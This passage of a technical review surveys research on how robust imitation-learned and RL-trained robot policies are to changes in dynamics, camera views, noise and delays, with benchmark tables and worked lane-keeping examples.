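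That result assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. With a finite number of demonstrations, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it also matters how different the environments are. Each environment has a set of shaping terms that its demonstrations cannot reveal, and an angle θ measures how far apart two such sets are. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then the loss in any new environment is at most proportional to

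ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

An angle of 60° multiplies ε̂ by 4, and an angle of 6° by about 365. The constant in front can also be very large, because it grows exponentially with the effective horizon under the usual entropy bonus. A single expert is enough if the new dynamics are close to the old ones.

In tests on a windy grid, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Rewards learned under stronger winds, which made the two environments more different, transferred better to a south wind. The experiments used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations, far too many to collect by hand, even though the grid was small.

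Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this number by choosing where the expert should demonstrate next. After a warm-up, their method picks the environment expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In a test with 100 small mazes, a version without the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes with no reachable goal, where the simulated expert wanders at random and so shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding.

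They also compared methods on randomly generated problems with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations and tested it on 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for two collections of training environments. In one collection, the environments all differed from each other by about the same amount, while in the other, some were much more alike than others.

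| Method | Environments demonstrated | Policy under new dynamics | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | One | Reused | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | One | Retrained | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | Retrained | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME (robust imitation) | Several | Reused | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, environments in turn | Several | Retrained | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, environments chosen actively, no warm-up | Several | Retrained | 2.86 | 12.63 |

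With demonstrations from only one environment, retraining on a learned reward did worse than reusing a cloned policy. This is strong evidence against the general claim that IRL is more robust, although these rewards could depend on actions, and restricting them to states might have helped. According to the theory, more data would not fix the problem, because only part of the loss shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal.

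Much of the improvement comes from variety in the demonstrations, which can also help a single policy that is reused without retraining. RIME, which learns such a policy, came close to the IRL methods in the first collection. It did much worse in the second, where a reward learned from well-chosen environments had a clear advantage.

### What a transferable reward costs

A learned reward can make a system robust to large, lasting changes in the dynamics if someone notices the change and reuses the reward to retrain the policy or to plan. It does not protect a policy already in use from sudden changes, such as a patch of ice.

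Learning a reward that transfers requires either a justified assumption about its form or demonstrations under several different dynamics. Each new environment then requires another round of RL. Villin and colleagues could solve their small problems exactly, but a real robot would need a good simulator of the new conditions or many trials in them.

Errors in the reward also carry over into the new policy. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this effect by estimating the reward and the value function for the new environment together rather than in sequence. In a simulation of sepsis treatment with 2,500 expert episodes, this cut the squared error in the estimated action values from 5.41 to 3.17, but the resulting policy's loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The method also needs an assumption to choose among the many rewards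 that fit the demonstrations. Hao and colleagues fixed the reward for giving no treatment. If that assumption is wrong, the transferred policy can be wrong even if everything else is estimated accurately.

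## How much do small perturbations degrade cloned and reinforcement-trained policies?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that small changes, such as a bumped camera or a motor that responds late, can cut a policy's success rate from nearly 100% to almost zero, while other changes that look just as large do little harm. There is much less evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes policies more robust, and the most direct comparisons use a reward that researchers supplied, not one inferred from demonstrations.

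### Sensitivity and recovery

Perturbing one observation may change a policy's next action a little or a lot. Even if the action changes little, the robot may fail to get back on course, and the reverse is also possible.

Suppose the van is x metres to the right of the lane's centre, and each steering action u moves it sideways, so that x′ = x + u. Policy A steers by u = −0.5x and policy B by u = +0.02x. The van is in the centre when a single faulty reading puts it 10 centimetres to the right.

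| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the next action | 5 cm | 0.2 cm |
| Distance off course 10 steps later | 0.005 cm | 0.24 cm |
| 100 steps later | 0 | 1.4 cm |
| 300 steps later | 0 | 76 cm |

Policy B is 25 times less sensitive to the faulty reading, but the van ends up on the roadside verge. A policy that never steers would be completely insensitive to the reading, but it would also never correct the van's course.

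Recovery also depends on what the policy can observe. If the sensor reading stays wrong by 10 centimetres, policy A settles 10 centimetres off centre, because it steers by that reading. Malili's experiments with offset sensors measured sensitivity and its later consequences separately, and Goyal measured recovery using nudges. Most other tests report only a success rate, which combines sensitivity and recovery.

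### Worst-case changes to the image

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) added a small, fixed pattern to every camera image a robot received during a task. They computed a separate pattern for each trained policy, raising that policy's training loss on the demonstrations as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than about 6% of its range.

The experiments covered five kinds of cloning on three simulated tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can to another bin (Can), and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). The table gives success rates in per cent before and after adding the pattern, each from 150 runs.

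| Method | How it chooses an action | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Predicts one action directly | 97 → 7 | 76 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
| LSTM-GMM | Uses a memory of earlier images to predict a range of likely actions | 95 → 0 | 90 → 5 | 51 → 0 |
| Implicit BC | Scores many candidate actions and takes the best | 76 → 69 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Diffusion policy | Gradually removes noise from a random plan | 100 → 47 | 97 → 0 | 96 → 1 |
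| VQ-BeT | Picks from a learned vocabulary of short movements | 100 → 41 | 97 → 1 | 59 → 2 |

Only implicit BC withstood the perturbations, and only on the Lift task. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the randomness in its search for an action protects it. Results from the Can and Square tasks can't be used to test that idea, because implicit BC almost never succeeded on them even with clean images. The diffusion policy and VQ-BeT kept some of their ability on Lift, but their results varied widely between repetitions.

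Random patterns of the same maximum strength did far less damage. The diffusion policy succeeded in at least 96% of runs on every task, and plain cloning did about as well as it did with clean images. LSTM-GMM on Lift was the main exception, at 41%. The worst-case results therefore do not predict well how a policy would perform with a grainy camera, and they matter mainly where someone might tamper with the images.

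A pattern made to disrupt one policy sometimes disrupted others. On the Can task, the pattern for one diffusion policy cut the success rate of separately trained diffusion policies to 0% and that of plain cloning to 1%. On the Lift task, other diffusion policies still succeeded 97% of the time. Kalra and colleagues think this is because Lift tolerates larger errors in the arm's movements.

These experiments mostly measure sensitivity. The pattern is the one that most disturbs single predictions on the expert's states, and it is in every image, so the policy never gets the clean image it would need to recover. All five methods are forms of cloning, so the study does not show whether RL would have helped.

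### Robot models in altered scenes

A vision-language-action (VLA) model, such as the π₀.₅ model in Crosby and colleagues' kitchen tests, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Researchers often compare VLA models on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, where many succeed more than 90% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test reuses the training tasks with slightly different object positions.

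In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives the percentage success rates of three of them. OpenVLA-OFT and π₀, the predecessor of π₀.₅, learned from demonstrations. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT further trained with RL.

| Change | π₀ | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Camera position or angle | 15.8 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
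| Arm's starting pose | 6.6 | 37.2 | 36.7 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 87.9 |
| Background | 78.5 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Image noise or blur | 79.4 | 76.7 | 73.8 |
| Object layout | 70.4 | 77.1 | 76.5 |

The two most damaging changes, moving the camera and starting the arm in an unfamiliar pose, alter the geometry of the task. After the camera moves, the same image position corresponds to a different place on the table. With an unfamiliar starting pose, the policy has to reach the demonstrated path, so this is the closest of the seven changes to a test of recovery.

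After a change to the external camera, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a second camera on the robot's wrist succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with only 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera.

OpenVLA-OFT scored highly under reworded instructions, but much of this apparent robustness came from ignoring the instructions. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, the model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate dropped almost to zero, and it often carried on with the original task.

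Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with objects. When they moved the target, the arm still reached for where it usually was, and when they removed it, the arm closed its gripper on nothing. Success fell to zero for OpenVLA (the model from which OpenVLA-OFT was developed) and π₀ once an object had moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, and for π₀.₅ once it had moved somewhat more than 0.4. These policies fail because their actions change too little when the scene changes, so making them less sensitive to their input would make the problem worse.

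Fei and colleagues' layout scores look much better than Zhou and colleagues' results, partly because the layout changes in Fei's tests include adding irrelevant objects, which several models handled easily. Figures for "object position" from different benchmarks are hardly comparable unless we know how far the objects moved.

Newer models have fixed some of these weaknesses, but which ones varies by model. *LIBERO-Plus*, with 10,030 altered tasks, is now a standard test. According to *DIVA* (2026), its official rules allow training only on the unaltered demonstrations.

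- *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) presents a model that expresses movements relative to a local frame of reference instead of fixed room coordinates. It scored 69.7% with a changed camera and 66.0% with a changed starting pose.
- The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost less than two points to changes in lighting, background or image noise. A changed camera reduced it from 88.6% to 9.8%.
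- *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% with changed starting poses, but 60.9% with a changed camera and 58.4% with a changed layout.

More varied demonstrations also help with some perturbations more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose.

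### Noise, delay and lost commands

Unlike those changes, some of the tests in *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) disturb the robot while it is moving. The paper tested seven VLA models on 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, in 93,800 runs. The models succeeded between 79% and 97% of the time without a disturbance, and between 40% and 63% of the time averaged over all the disturbances.

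The results for two of the models show how much the kind of disturbance matters. Each cell gives percentages from the mildest setting to the strongest.

| Disturbance | π₀.₅ | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 92.5 |
| Image compression (JPEG quality 90, 50, 20) | 74.5, 68.0, 59.5 | 70.0, 62.0, 63.0 |
| Noise in the executed action (0.01, 0.05, 0.1) | 73.0, 73.5, 68.5 | 63.5, 59.0, 51.0 |
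| Lost commands (5%, 10%, 20%) | 73.5, 76.5, 72.5 | 64.5, 70.0, 64.0 |
| Delayed commands (1, 3, 5 steps) | 72.5, 63.5, 35.0 | 59.0, 44.0, 14.5 |
| Noise in the reported hand position (1, 3, 5 cm) | 68.5, 48.0, 31.0 | 52.0, 24.0, 11.5 |

The test set-up, rather than the disturbance, may account for part of the first drop in each row. JPEG compression at quality 90 is barely visible, yet it lowered π₀.₅'s success rate by more than 22 points, about as much as losing a twentieth of its commands. Nearly every other mild disturbance lowered these two models' success rates by 20 points or more. π₀.₅ also succeeded more often with five irrelevant objects on the table (93.0%) than with one (75.5%).

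Comparing the mildest setting with the strongest avoids most of this problem. By that measure, π₀.₅ lost only 4.5 points when action noise increased tenfold, but 37.5 points when the delay grew from one step to five. All seven models got worse as the delay increased. A constant delay is harder to correct than a lost command because each command arrives after the arm has moved from where the policy observed it. After a lost command, the arm pauses for one step and the policy can continue from there.

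Qi and colleagues' results for GAIL on Hopper under action noise are not comparable with these fixed-arm results, because a hopping robot can fall over.

### Cloned and RL-trained versions of the same model

A fairer comparison trains one model by cloning and by reinforcement learning, then applies the same perturbations to both versions. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did this with OpenVLA on a simulated task of picking up an object and placing it in a container. The training scenes varied in table, object and layout.

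The researchers supplied the reward themselves: 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object, and 1 for placing it correctly. The RL version first learned from 140 demonstrations, then practised. For the cloned version, they used up to 64,000 demonstrations, but performance levelled off at about 16,000, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain its weaknesses.

In familiar conditions the two versions performed about equally well. With unfamiliar objects and tables, the RL version's success rate was 42.6% higher. Its advantage depended on the type of change:

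- With altered textures, tables and image noise, the two were about equally robust.
- With unfamiliar objects, RL did clearly better.
- With unfamiliar object positions, unfamiliar starting poses, or an object that moved during the attempt, RL did much better.

Recovery matters most in the last group. The RL version had learned to try again after a failed grasp, while the cloned version carried on as though it were holding the object. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the experience each version had in training. The RL version's arm had covered a much wider area and more hand orientations during practice, whereas the demonstrations followed the efficient paths of a motion-planning program and probably contained few mistakes to recover from.

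RIPT-VLA seems to contradict this result. It was also trained by RL with a supplied reward, for completing the task, but in Fei and colleagues' tests it was always within three points of OpenVLA-OFT. With a changed starting pose, where Liu and colleagues found a large benefit, both models succeeded about 37% of the time.

The most likely explanation is that the policies encountered different situations during RL training. Liu and colleagues' model performed poorly at first and trained in deliberately varied scenes, so it made many mistakes and had many chances to correct them. RIPT-VLA started from a model that already succeeded on about 97% of the standard tasks, so further training on those tasks would rarely have put it in unfamiliar situations. If this is right, RL makes a policy more robust to the kinds of disturbance that occur during training but does little about others.

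Neither comparison shows that RL was necessary. Liu and colleagues did not give the cloned version demonstrations of recovery, which DAgger or noise injection would have provided. They also tested only one type of task, and only in simulation. RL took about 42 hours on a large graphics processor, a computing demand that *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as the main drawback.

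The results are also little evidence about inferred rewards. A learned reward might be wrong in exactly the unfamiliar states where the policy has to recover. A direct check on whether the object is in the container does not have this problem.

### Training a policy to return

*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) is meant to build recovery into cloning without practice or new data. It adds a penalty to the usual loss for any policy that would make small deviations from the demonstrations grow.

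To find out whether they would grow, the method needs a model of how actions move the robot. Combining this with the slope of the policy (how fast its action changes with the state) gives a matrix that describes how a small deviation changes over time. Each eigenvalue σᵢ of the matrix describes one pattern of deviation, which grows if the real part of σᵢ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The training loss is

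Σ ‖π(s) − a‖² + λ Σᵢ max(0, Re σᵢ)

where the sums run over the demonstrated states, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the van example, the matrix is a single number, the slope of the policy. Policy A, with a slope of −0.5, incurs no penalty, while policy B, with a slope of +0.02, does. The policy that never steers also incurs no penalty, because its deviations stay the same size. The penalty therefore discourages deviations from growing, but the ordinary cloning loss has to train the policy to return to the path.

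Often the robot has no model of its surroundings. In air hockey, for instance, it may be unable to predict how the puck will bounce. Stable-BC then applies the penalty only to the robot's own movements and adds a second penalty for reacting strongly to the surroundings. This keeps the arm steadier when the puck moves in an unfamiliar way, but too large a penalty would stop the arm from responding to the puck.

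Mehta and colleagues tested Stable-BC on a simulated drone flying between obstacles, with noise in its actions that was absent from the demonstrations. Stable-BC succeeded more often than plain cloning given the same number of demonstrations, and needed fewer demonstrations than DART, which disturbs the expert during recording. Stable-BC was also trained with an exact model of the drone. All the test flights were noisy, so the results don't show whether Stable-BC made the drone more resistant to noise or better at flying in general.

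In a simulated junction, Stable-BC drove better than plain cloning when the other driver stopped giving way and when the car started from unfamiliar positions. In an air hockey test with a real robot arm and demonstrations from ten people, Stable-BC hit the puck back more times in a row than plain cloning when trained on 15, 60 or 120 seconds of data. With 1,200 seconds the two methods were about equal, so here its extra penalty mainly made up for a lack of data.

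The guarantee relies on a linear approximation that holds only close to the demonstrated states, so it covers a small push much better than a large one.

### Correcting the motion underneath the policy

Even a policy that recovers well can be pushed off course by a steady force. Suppose a crosswind moves the van 2 centimetres to the right at every step. Policy A then settles 4 centimetres from the centre, where its correction balances the wind.

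Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, leave this kind of disturbance to a second controller, which sits between the policy and the motors. It works in a fast loop:

1. Use a model of the undisturbed system to predict the next state.
2. Compare the prediction with the measured state, and treat the difference as the effect of a disturbance.
3. Smooth this estimate, and add a command that cancels it.

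For the van, the controller would detect that each step ends 2 centimetres too far to the right and subtract 2 centimetres from the steering command. It needs an upper limit on the wind's strength, but it doesn't need training or the actual strength in advance.

The policy above it comes from Taylor Series Imitation Learning (TaSIL), an earlier method that matches both the expert's actions and their slopes. Copying the slope means copying how the expert responds to small deviations. Gahlawat and colleagues measure the imitation gap as a distance between states instead of a loss of return, and bound it by a sum:

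total gap ≤ ρ_policy + ρ_disturbance

The first term covers imitation errors and shrinks roughly as log(n)/n with n demonstrations. The second covers disturbances and errors in the model and does not depend on n, so more demonstrations of calm driving would not reduce it.

Such a bound could be useful for aircraft and other systems that need certification, but its conditions are strict. The expert must keep the modelled system stable, the disturbance must not grow too fast with the state, and the learned policy must keep the undisturbed system within bounds. Gahlawat and colleagues acknowledge that TaSIL does not directly guarantee the third condition.

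The paper's only experiment is a small simulation with four state variables and 20 demonstrations. Used on its own, TaSIL followed the expert closely in the undisturbed system but became unstable in the disturbed one. Adding the second controller kept the gap between the learned policy and the expert bounded. The experiment did not compare this combination against noise injection or a policy trained under disturbance.

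The controller also depends on accurate measurements. It can compensate for wind, friction or an unexpected load, but if a camera gives the wrong position, it will steer the robot to the wrong place.
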